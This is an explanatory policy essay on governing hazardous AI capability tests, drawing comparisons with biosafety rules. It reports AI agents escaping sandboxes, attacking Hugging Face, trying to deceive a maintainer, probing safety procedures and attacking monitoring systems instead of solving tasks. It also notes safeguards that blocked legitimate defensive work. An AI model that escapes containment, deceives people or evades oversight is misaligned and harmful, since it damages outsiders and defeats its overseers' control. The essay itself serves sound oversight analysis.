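Developers could also make AI tests more realistic by borrowing from penetration testing. A developer that finds its simulated networks too simple could pay a company to let an agent attack the company's real network, with backups ready and the company's security staff watching. The agent would face real defenders, which AISI's simulated company network lacked. This isn't as good as giving the agent the whole internet, but it may be enough to learn how a model copes with a well-run network.

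A contract restrains people partly because they have something to lose. A human tester who exceeds the agreed scope may lose a career or go to prison, and will usually phone the client when in doubt. An AI agent doesn't face those consequences, so technical limits must also enforce the written scope. This contractual approach also doesn't extend to the worst biological risks, because nobody can accept a pandemic on behalf of everyone else the way a company can accept damage to its own network.

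### Where the comparison with AI holds

The incidents of 2026 put AI developers in much the same position as virologists. The developer gets the result and the commercial benefit, while the break-in happens to a company like Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, finds it strange that AI companies escape the rules that apply to virologists. In her satirical *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retells the AI incidents as a series of virus leaks and imagines the public asking first for an investigation and then, as the leaks continue, for stricter regulation and outside oversight. A virus that leaked as often as these agents did would be far more dangerous than the agents have been, but the contrast in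 regulation is fair. Virologists answer to their institutions and to several levels of government, and they have to report even possible exposures.

Developers also have a selfish reason to want such rules. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) points out that a major laboratory accident could erode public support for the life sciences, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. One careless tester could similarly reduce public support for the rest of the AI industry.

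Graded containment also suits AI testing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends it for biological research that uses AI, with a review before the work starts and again during it. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, but its standards mostly concern how to release a model and prevent its theft, while a biosafety level describes the room where the experiment happens. The sandbox rules that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2026 are a closer equivalent, although the three organisations have no common scale. On such a scale, written chemistry questions might need only secure storage, while a persistent agent with hacking tools would need a sealed network, live monitoring and someone ready to stop it.

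Timing matters as much as the scale. The scientists at Asilomar started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence of safety came in. AISI instead started with a permissive rule on internet access, which suited weak models, and kept it as the models grew stronger. Starting with strict rules makes research somewhat less convenient and informative, but it is safer when the hazard is growing and nobody knows how quickly.

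Biology also shows that a hazard can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. The American rules of 2012 relied on a list of 15 agents. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that such lists are easy to follow but miss new dangers and can give a false sense of security. They want AI testers to ask what a model enables someone to do, starting with anything that could cause a pandemic, rather than whether it knows about particular pathogens. But a broad definition can also catch work with little risk, as happened with the suspended tuberculosis projects. Focusing on the most severe outcomes, as Pannu and colleagues propose, would help to avoid this.

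### Where it breaks down

If virologists don't do the ferret experiment, the virus it would have created won't exist unless nature produces it, but cancelling a hacking test doesn't make a model less capable. The developer's staff may already be using the model, and millions of customers may soon do so. Forbidding a capability test therefore removes the risk of the test itself but leaves the larger risk from the model, and makes that risk harder to see.

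The benefits of AI tests are also more immediate. A test of Claude Mythos Preview led within weeks to a limited release. Finding a mutation in ferrets helps only if someone monitors birds, spots the mutation in time and has a vaccine ready, so supporters of gain-of-function research mostly have to point to benefits in future outbreaks.

Stolen AI models are easier to copy than stolen viruses. A thief needs a laboratory and skill to keep a virus alive, but can make unlimited perfect copies of a model's weights, and no one can recall them. Viruses are more dangerous in another respect, because they reproduce without a thief's help and no laboratory can switch them off. In the incidents of 2026, the models were still running on computers that the testers or developers controlled, so the attacks ended when staff stopped the runs. Staff could not stop an agent this way if it had copied its own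 weights to outside machines, so there is good reason to treat tests of self-copying more like work at BSL-4 than like an ordinary hacking challenge.

The biggest difference between virus research and AI testing is that a virus doesn't try to escape. It may get out through a torn glove by chance, but it doesn't search for weaknesses, study the safety procedures or leave information for later viruses. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of all three. Biosafety rules assume that the danger comes from accidents and from people. A laboratory's safety record is useful because next year's viruses will be no better at escaping than last year's. A sandbox's record is less useful because it shows only that the sandbox held earlier models, and a more capable model may find a hole that they missed.

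AI testers therefore need the kind of deliberate escape test that Anthropic now recommends to its partners. Biosafety does not provide such a test, and prisons and banks are more useful models than laboratories for this part of the problem.

The American pathogen rules would also be hard to copy directly, because they work mainly as conditions on federal research grants. Frontier developers pay for most of their own work, so similar conditions would miss most of the AI tests that matter.

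### When measuring becomes creating

The claim that a test only measures what is already there is true of some tests and not of others. Open Philanthropy distinguishes methods that change a model's weights, such as fine-tuning, from those that change how people use it, such as better prompts and tools. The common methods fall roughly along a scale:

| Method | What the testers change | Whether it adds a dangerous ability |
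|---|---|---|
| **Switching off classifiers** | A separate program | No |
| **Better prompts, more time, more attempts** | How they use the model | Rarely |
| **Specialised tools** | What the model can call on | Sometimes |
| **Training away refusals** | The weights | Little, though the model becomes more willing |
| **Training on the dangerous task** | The weights | Often |
| **Training on new experimental results** | The weights, using facts that nobody had before | Almost certainly |

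The weights aren't a perfect dividing line. A helpful-only model has different weights but roughly the same knowledge. A model connected to protein-design software keeps its weights, but the two together may be able to do things that neither could do alone.

A better way to judge a test is to ask what new thing it creates and whether an attacker could have got that just as easily without it. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows why both questions matter. As a safety measure, the developers of a model trained on genomes left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. They then published the model, and within a few weeks other scientists had trained it on such viruses.

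Those scientists gave the model something its developers had deliberately withheld, so their work looks like gain-of-function research. It was also a fair measurement of the risk, because anyone with the published weights and public data could have done the same. A developer that ran this experiment privately before publishing the weights would have learned that its safety measure hardly worked. If the developer had instead kept the weights to itself, it would have learned less from the experiment about what outsiders could do, and it would have created a more dangerous model than any outsider could have made.

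Some testers want much more of this training. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate the danger unless they train special versions to see how far a model can go on a task such as designing new biological weapons. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to this, and it had published little evidence that it followed through. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* is less demanding and treats training on similar tasks as a bonus.

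The argument is strong for models whose weights a company plans to publish. If outsiders can reach a model only through the company's own service, the new version would mainly show what someone who stole the weights could make, so training on a closely related but harmless task seems a better first step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares models built to misbehave for research to laboratory mice. Researchers who build such models face a similar choice between a mild version of the problem and the full one.

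Testers who train a dangerous version of an AI model can delete it afterwards, which is easier than making sure every vial of a virus is gone. But the method for making the model remains.

Under the American pathogen policy, if work that looked acceptable turns out to be of the banned kind, researchers must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. AI testers who train a model to find out how close it is to a dangerous ability could likewise decide in advance which result would make them stop, before the training gives the model that ability.

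The policy's definition would suit AI less well. It covers work that seeks a dangerous outcome or has a substantial risk of producing one. Training a model to design pathogens would meet the first condition. Ordinary training of a frontier model could meet the second, since Mythos Preview became skilled at writing exploits without being explicitly trained to. A rule with this wording would apply to building many frontier models more readily than to most of the tests on them.

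## Whether the most hazardous tests should be forbidden

Under the American pathogen rules of 2026, good containment no longer makes a banned experiment eligible for federal money. A similar rule for AI would forbid some tests however careful the testers were. The obvious candidates are running persistent hacking agents with few safeguards and a route to the internet, testing whether a model can copy itself to outside machines, training a model to have a dangerous ability, and doing laboratory work close to a real weapon.

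### Few people ask for an outright ban

Most of the demands that followed the Hugging Face attack were for measures other than a ban on hazardous tests. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* mentions calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* cites the ban on funding dangerous virus research as an example of firm government action, but its main complaint is that AI development isn't slowing down. *Restricting dangerous research* is more relevant to such a ban. It reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research for lessons on limiting or prohibiting some kinds of AI research. It focuses on research that makes AI more dangerous, which would include some tests but not most.

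Axios reports that the frontier companies have jointly backed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. These proposals concern how fast to build models and would not forbid the tests.

Few people advocate a ban, so the case for one has to be put together from objections raised for other purposes. The case is stronger than the small number of advocates suggests.

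### Outsiders never agreed to the risk

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the open-source maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive had no part in AISI's. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes AISI's account of its incident. In response, a reader asked what gave these organisations the right to attack anyone else. The reader thought the testers had known that models without safeguards were prone to such behaviour, and hoped somebody would sue them.

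A company may take risks with its own network to learn something useful, but it can't take them with a stranger's just because many people would benefit from the answer.

On the other hand, people bear many risks they never agreed to, such as those from traffic, chemical plants and aircraft overhead. Most people accept this if the risk is small, the activity is worthwhile and someone is held responsible for any damage. Outsiders haven't agreed to the risk from an untested model either. If a ban on a test led a developer to release a model that helped criminals break into thousands of companies, the ban would have left those companies worse off.

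But this reply only covers risks that a test needs to take, and most hacking tests don't need open internet access. AISI could fairly say in July that it hadn't expected agents to attack strangers, but testers can no longer say that. The lack of consent is a good enough reason not to repeat the July tests in the same form, but it doesn't justify forbidding sealed tests or tests on the network of a company that has volunteered.

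### Containment has failed at capable organisations

In July, Anthropic wrote that testing a model without its usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". By that standard, at least four of its own challenges were unsafe. OpenAI and AISI also failed to keep their agents away from outsiders, though AISI had not tried to cut its agents off from the internet. These three are among the best-funded testers in the world, so smaller ones would probably do no better.

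Repairs haven't settled whether the most hazardous tests should be forbidden. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company built an offline environment and then had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Models are also getting better at breaking into computer systems in general. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI has built.

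Still, OpenAI's models found those weaknesses while people were looking for them, which is the best time to find them. A sandbox should also be easier to defend than a company network, because a company has to let in employees, customers and suppliers, while a sandbox needs almost no connections.

The record justifies assuming that a new sandbox leaks until serious attempts to break out of it have failed, but it doesn't show that no sandbox could be good enough. A leak during most hacking tests would be bad, but staff could repair the damage. Tests of self-copying need much stronger evidence of containment.

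### Results can become an excuse to build more

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that when a model passes a test, people still dispute whether it is dangerous, and companies move on to a harder one. A developer could continue like this for years, producing a report each time to show that it had taken the risk seriously. Axios notes that Anthropic used to argue that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

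OpenAI's model Astra is an awkward case for defenders of testing. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it planned to release Astra soon. Anyone who thinks a company shouldn't release such a model at all could reasonably say that the test had changed very little.

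Testing did lead OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra turned down 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the tests, OpenAI would have had the same commercial reasons to release the model and fewer reasons to delay or restrict it.

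Developers can explain away a bad result because nobody has to decide before the test what result would stop a release. Banning the test would remove evidence of danger, and developers would still be tempted to release the system. But the case for a test is weaker when the developer is likely to explain away the result, since outsiders would then bear the test's risk without benefiting from it.

### Without stronger models there would be less to test

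If developers stopped training more capable models, they wouldn't need to find out what the next one could do. This would remove more of the risk than any sandbox could. Testing would still continue, because testers keep finding new abilities in old models, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. Governments would also want a way to judge when development could safely resume. A halt would have to include every serious competitor, and no current proposal has achieved this.

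In any case, this is an argument for stopping development, not for forbidding the tests while development continues.

The OpenAI incident began during training, so a ban on tests might not have prevented it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that this timing is key to understanding what went wrong. Anyone who wants to forbid hazardous tests should also want to forbid hazardous training, which would make the ban far more expensive and much harder to pass.

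A ban would also hinder some defensive research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks how anyone could test a detector for a dangerous combination of abilities without building part of that combination. Giving the model simulated tools only partly solves this, because such tests show more about a model's willingness to do harm than about its ability.

### Guarding every model without testing it

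A developer that gives up a hazardous test can assume the model has the ability the test would have measured, and protect the model accordingly. This is the best alternative to testing, and developers already do it for short periods. On 7 August, after some internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and to keep testing in the meantime. Anthropic had taken a similar approach to the risk that Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons.

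Applying this to every model would take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI has also warned users that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate defensive work. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with Western commercial models, their safeguards blocked the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights. Brian Williamson, a technology consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, argues from this that restrictions mostly hold back defenders, because sophisticated attackers will get capable models anyway. His argument is about access to models and can't justify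 a test that breaks into a stranger's network, but it is a good reason not to put the heaviest safeguards on every model indefinitely.

Assuming the worst is also difficult in practice, because developers have to design safeguards against particular abilities, and without tests they have to guess which ones the model might have. Their safeguards might not cover an ability they did not expect. The approach is also of little use for models whose weights a company publishes, since users can remove most protections. For those models, assuming the worst would mean never publishing the weights.

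### Comparing three policies

A simple calculation can show when a test is worth its risk. Its figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 1,000, and fully effective safeguards cost 50. A test detects 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The test itself does an expected harm of 1, meaning the average over many such tests. The developer can then choose between three policies:

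| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Loss from unguarded dangerous models | Harm from the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release without testing** | 0 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0 | **200** |
| **Guard every model without testing** | 50 | 0 | 0 | **50** |
| **Test, and guard the models found to be dangerous** | 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 | 1 | **30** |

Testing has the lowest total loss of the policies here, but not by a wide margin. Apart from the expected harm from the test itself, its losses add up to 29, compared with 50 for guarding every model. Guarding every model therefore becomes the better policy once the expected harm from the test exceeds 21.

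The detection rate matters just as much. If the test finds only 80% of dangerous models, the safeguards cost 8, the missed models cost 40, and the total is 49, which is barely better than guarding every model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A tester therefore can't know how many dangerous models the test has missed, and can't be confident that testing is better than guarding every model.

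Developers also have to act on the dangers a test detects. If a developer explains away a warning, it releases that model without safeguards, just as if the test had missed the danger. When a test detects 90% of dangerous models, testing loses its advantage once the developer ignores about 12% of the warnings. The complaint about excuses therefore matters even if developers explain away only a small share of warnings.

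The choice also depends on the chance, *p*, that a model is dangerous. With the other figures unchanged, testing costs 145*p* + 1, while applying safeguards to every model costs 50 whatever the value of *p*. The two costs are equal when *p* is about 34%. Above that, so many models would need safeguards that the developer may as well apply them to all. Below about 0.1%, releasing models untested costs less than testing them.

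The most capable models may already be above 34% for hacking. If so, developers should assume that the next model is dangerous, and they have little need for a test that only shows whether it is. They would still need tests to find out what kind of protection the model requires and whether to release it. Those purposes justify some hazardous tests, but fewer than developers now run.

### What the sum leaves out

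The total cost doesn't show who bears it. If the developer guards every model, it bears all 50. If it tests, its own expected cost falls to 9, but the public faces a new expected loss of 21. The total is lower, but much of what remains has moved from the company that profits from the model to people who don't, which is what the consent objection is about. In practice the division is less clear, because heavy safeguards also burden customers and defenders, as Hugging Face discovered.

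The figure of 1 for the test's expected harm could also be badly wrong if the test had a tiny chance of ending in catastrophe. If a catastrophe counted as a harm of 50,000, a one in 2,500 chance of it would add 20 to the expected harm and wipe out the advantage of testing. For a new kind of agent, nobody can yet tell a risk of one in 2,500 from one in 25,000. The worst likely outcome of a hacking test in a sealed network is probably limited enough for the calculation to be some guide, but the result for a test that could release a pathogen or a self-copying model would depend almost entirely on a guess.

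Real safeguards are not fully effective, either. If they prevented 95% of the loss, guarding every model would cost 60 and testing would cost 39, so the gap would hardly change. But tests also help developers build better safeguards. If safeguards designed without testing prevented only 90% of the loss, guarding every model would cost 70, while testing would still cost 39. This is a strong argument for testing, and simply comparing the policies can easily leave it out.

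### Making the release wait for the test

Many hazardous tests could be worth running in a good enough sandbox, so none of this supports a general ban. But if testers can't contain a test, the test should wait, and so should any release or further training that depends on its result.

A release depends on a test if a bad result would change whether the developer released the model, to whom, or with what safeguards. If the developer has already adopted safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result, the release may not depend on the test, in which case it can go ahead while the test waits.

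Without the second half of the rule, postponing a test would make matters worse. A developer whose sandbox leaked could cancel the test on safety grounds and release the model untested, which was by far the worst policy in the table. Linking release to the test also gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for better containment.

The same pressure could instead lead a company that is losing money every week to persuade itself that its sandbox is ready. The rule should therefore require that someone with less to gain from the release judge the evidence, or at least that the company set and publish its conditions beforehand.

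While one developer holds back a model, a competitor may release one with the same abilities, and defenders then lose a head start like the one Anthropic gave them with Claude Mythos Preview. But the developer can use the time for safer tests, such as those with simulated tools or harmless stand-ins, and may find that it no longer needs the hazardous test.

Some tests might stay suspended indefinitely. Nobody needs to make a pandemic virus to find out whether a model's instructions for making one work, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would justify letting an agent copy itself to real machines outside the tester's control. For such tests, a ban would differ little in practice from a suspension. The choice matters much more for most hacking tests, because better evidence about the sandbox could allow suspended tests to resume, but not banned ones.

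### The suspensions of 2026

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all applied part of this rule in the summer of 2026. Besides tests, the companies suspended some training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | What stopped | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Its highest-risk hacking tests | About two months, until late September | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests |
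| **Anthropic: tests** | All hacking tests on 23 July | Briefly for its own tests; less than six weeks for outside testers of unreleased models | Stronger sandboxes and monitoring, and a commitment from partners to its new practices |
| **Anthropic: training** | Riskier training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks for most, longer for some | A live monitor, and for some tasks a manual review or a better monitor |
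| **OpenAI: research runs** | Frontier models' runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | It varied, and many were still paused on 18 August | Individual checks, then a move to more secure systems |
| **OpenAI: current models** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| **OpenAI: largest run** | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour |

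OpenAI had more than one reason for its pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made them more urgent. The other reason was Astra. OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical threshold, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. The written commitment apparently influenced the company's decision, even though keeping it set the company back. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment research to the new systems first, which was sensible because that work could help it decide whether to restart the rest.

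Most of the suspensions lasted weeks, while the American pause on funding the riskiest virus research lasted three years. By 23 October OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A short pause isn't necessarily bad, since some of the faults were easy to repair. It matters more whether the conditions for restarting were right.

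AISI handled this best. It announced in August which changes it would make before resuming, then reported in October on what it had done, so outsiders could compare the two. Anthropic explained most of its pauses only after it had lifted them. But even AISI mostly promised to put measures in place, without saying how well they had to work. For example, it promised live monitoring but didn't say what share of dangerous actions the monitoring had to catch, so a poor monitor could meet the condition.

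OpenAI came closer to requiring results, because it wanted more evidence of good behaviour before it restarted its largest run. It published results from a test it had built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's September simulations, Astra behaved worse than OpenAI's earlier models. A developer that relied only on its own test would have judged Astra too favourably.

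The suspensions also applied the rule unevenly. OpenAI came close to what the rule requires, because it held back training and parts of Astra's release as well as tests. AISI could suspend only its own work. At the start of September, AISI's highest-risk tests had been on hold for about a month, and OpenAI was already preparing to release Astra. AISI tests models by voluntary agreement, so it could not make OpenAI delay the release until the suspended tests were done.

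A permanent ban would have done more harm than these pauses did. AISI used its hardest simulated network only after it had resumed testing, and found that two models could beat it. Defenders can now use that information, which under a ban they would have learned only from an attack.

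## Who should permit, inspect and answer for the tests

If a hazardous test has to wait until its containment is good enough, someone must have the power to block it until then. At present that person usually works for the organisation that wants the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each approved their own hacking tests in 2026. After the incidents, each also decided when to restart testing and how much to publish.

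A developer has a conflict of interest, because delays cost it money while much of the harm from a break-in falls on other people. AISI has no product to sell, so its conflict is milder. But its staff wanted a realistic test, and they were judging the risks of their own design when they left internet access on for stronger models. Giving the decision to a government tester therefore doesn't guarantee an independent decision.

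Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Outside control would mean issuing permits for the tests, inspecting them, collecting accident reports and making someone pay for the damage. Different bodies could do these jobs, most of which are not yet required by law in most countries.

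### Permission

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any other enacted law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show compliance. Those that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

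Better access to a model makes a test more revealing but not safer. An evaluator may have that access and still have no say in whether the developer's sandbox is ready.

The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, and Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes their participation as voluntary. In practice, officials have already held back several models. Three proposals in Congress would put federal control on a legal footing, but none had become law by 4 December 2026:

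| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Introduced in the House in July and referred to committee; its Democratic co-author has since revised it | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | A discussion draft |
| **Who checks the models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and a power to block release |

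In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. It is the only one that currently has support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

All three proposals mainly address whether a model is safe to use, not whether a test of it is safe to run. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER bill, noticed this gap after the Hugging Face attack. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment and have the committee take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the original bill as pending in committee.

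The July version offered one indirect way to regulate tests. It required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and gave a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The official could presumably have made containment of hazardous tests one of them. Without that requirement, a company would have had to contain such tests only if it had chosen to include this in its framework.

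SAFE AI comes closer, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require a company to maintain a certain level of human oversight. But a rule that applies when a company starts using a model may come too late. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet during training.

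A rule for tests should therefore apply when an agent gets dangerous tools, has its safeguards switched off or could reach outside systems, whatever the company plans to do with the model. It should also cover the government's own evaluators. Otherwise SAFE AI would let them design and approve their own hazardous tests, as AISI once could.

Such a system would need staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a federal blueprint, points out that mandatory government review would be effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier companies, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

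Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competing firms may well be better at inventing tests, but deciding whether to expose the public to a test's risks is a different job, and a firm that depends on developers for business has a reason to approve it. The conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers in the July version of FRONTIER, described in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, would help. A small government team still seems a better choice for the few tests that need permission, especially since ordinary question sets and sealed, well-tried hacking challenges could go ahead without permission.

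### Inspection

An inspector can find problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to mention. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI is the most detailed example so far, though OpenAI largely set the terms.

OpenAI and the three researchers agreed on the work on 29 July, and the researchers started that evening. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

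OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier messages during training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had seven questions to answer, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had requested one of these, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the attack. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would be effective. Outsiders would have wanted those answers when deciding whether OpenAI should resume its tests.

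The researchers also couldn't run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much more complete set of 1,196. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

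OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. To keep the redactions from misleading readers, the two sides agreed that the report would open with a statement on whether anything important was missing. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

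METR took no payment for the analysis, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that it depends on good relationships with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. The report was damaging enough to OpenAI to make this believable. Still, an inspector that needs developers to invite it back will always have a reason to soften its criticism.

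METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published in July. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers could run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it interviewed staff and eventually received most of the transcripts, but it did not get access to the main model or a chance to study how training had produced the behaviour.

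Developers may fear that such access would expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved this problem. A developer can give an inspector a temporary account, limit access to what the job requires and have the inspector read the most sensitive documents on site.

Inspection is starting to become less voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Adam Schiff, the senator behind MONITOR, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that legislation should require all AI companies to have independent monitors. However, a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and can replace one that asks to see too much.

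#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave conflicting accounts of why the company had fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The researchers responded with an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

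OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say publicly what they had shared.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that they also feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree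 openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the messages that would settle it aren't public. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and someone can break a reasonable rule for good reasons. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, inspections may get worse, because employees who don't know exactly what they are allowed to disclose will probably tell the next inspector less.

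Staff should have written rules, set beforehand, on what they may tell an inspector, and should be able to report concerns without asking a manager. A law could protect staff who do this. A private agreement between a company and an evaluator protects them less, because the company can fire people based on its own reading of the agreement.

### Reporting

Inspectors can only investigate incidents they hear about. In 2026 testers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell, and some took much longer than others to do it. Pinsent Masons reports in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* that on the day AISI found the activity, it cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre. It later published a 35-page technical report. AISI is part of the government, so it had less reason than a company to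 fear telling the authorities.

California's frontier AI act of 2025 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but its definitions fit these incidents badly. As enacted, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers some models that deceive their developers to get round controls, so OpenAI might have had to report its agents for that. A break-in at another company that injured nobody doesn't clearly qualify.

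On 30 July 2026, 15 people, most of them from advocacy and research groups, wrote to President Trump about the Hugging Face attack (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked the administration to investigate, with the support of independent auditors, how the breach happened, whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They also asked for rules requiring companies to disclose their internal models' capabilities, their testing and their incidents.

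They credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, but the government had learned about it from the company responsible. Their request was reasonable, because federal investigators could have asked about the safeguards and repairs that METR's agreement with OpenAI left out.

Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic with questions on 10 August, received a reply two weeks later and called it insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered most of his questions or released its logs. He wanted to know how often the models it used internally had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, and whether it had told anyone. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was supposed to check for it.

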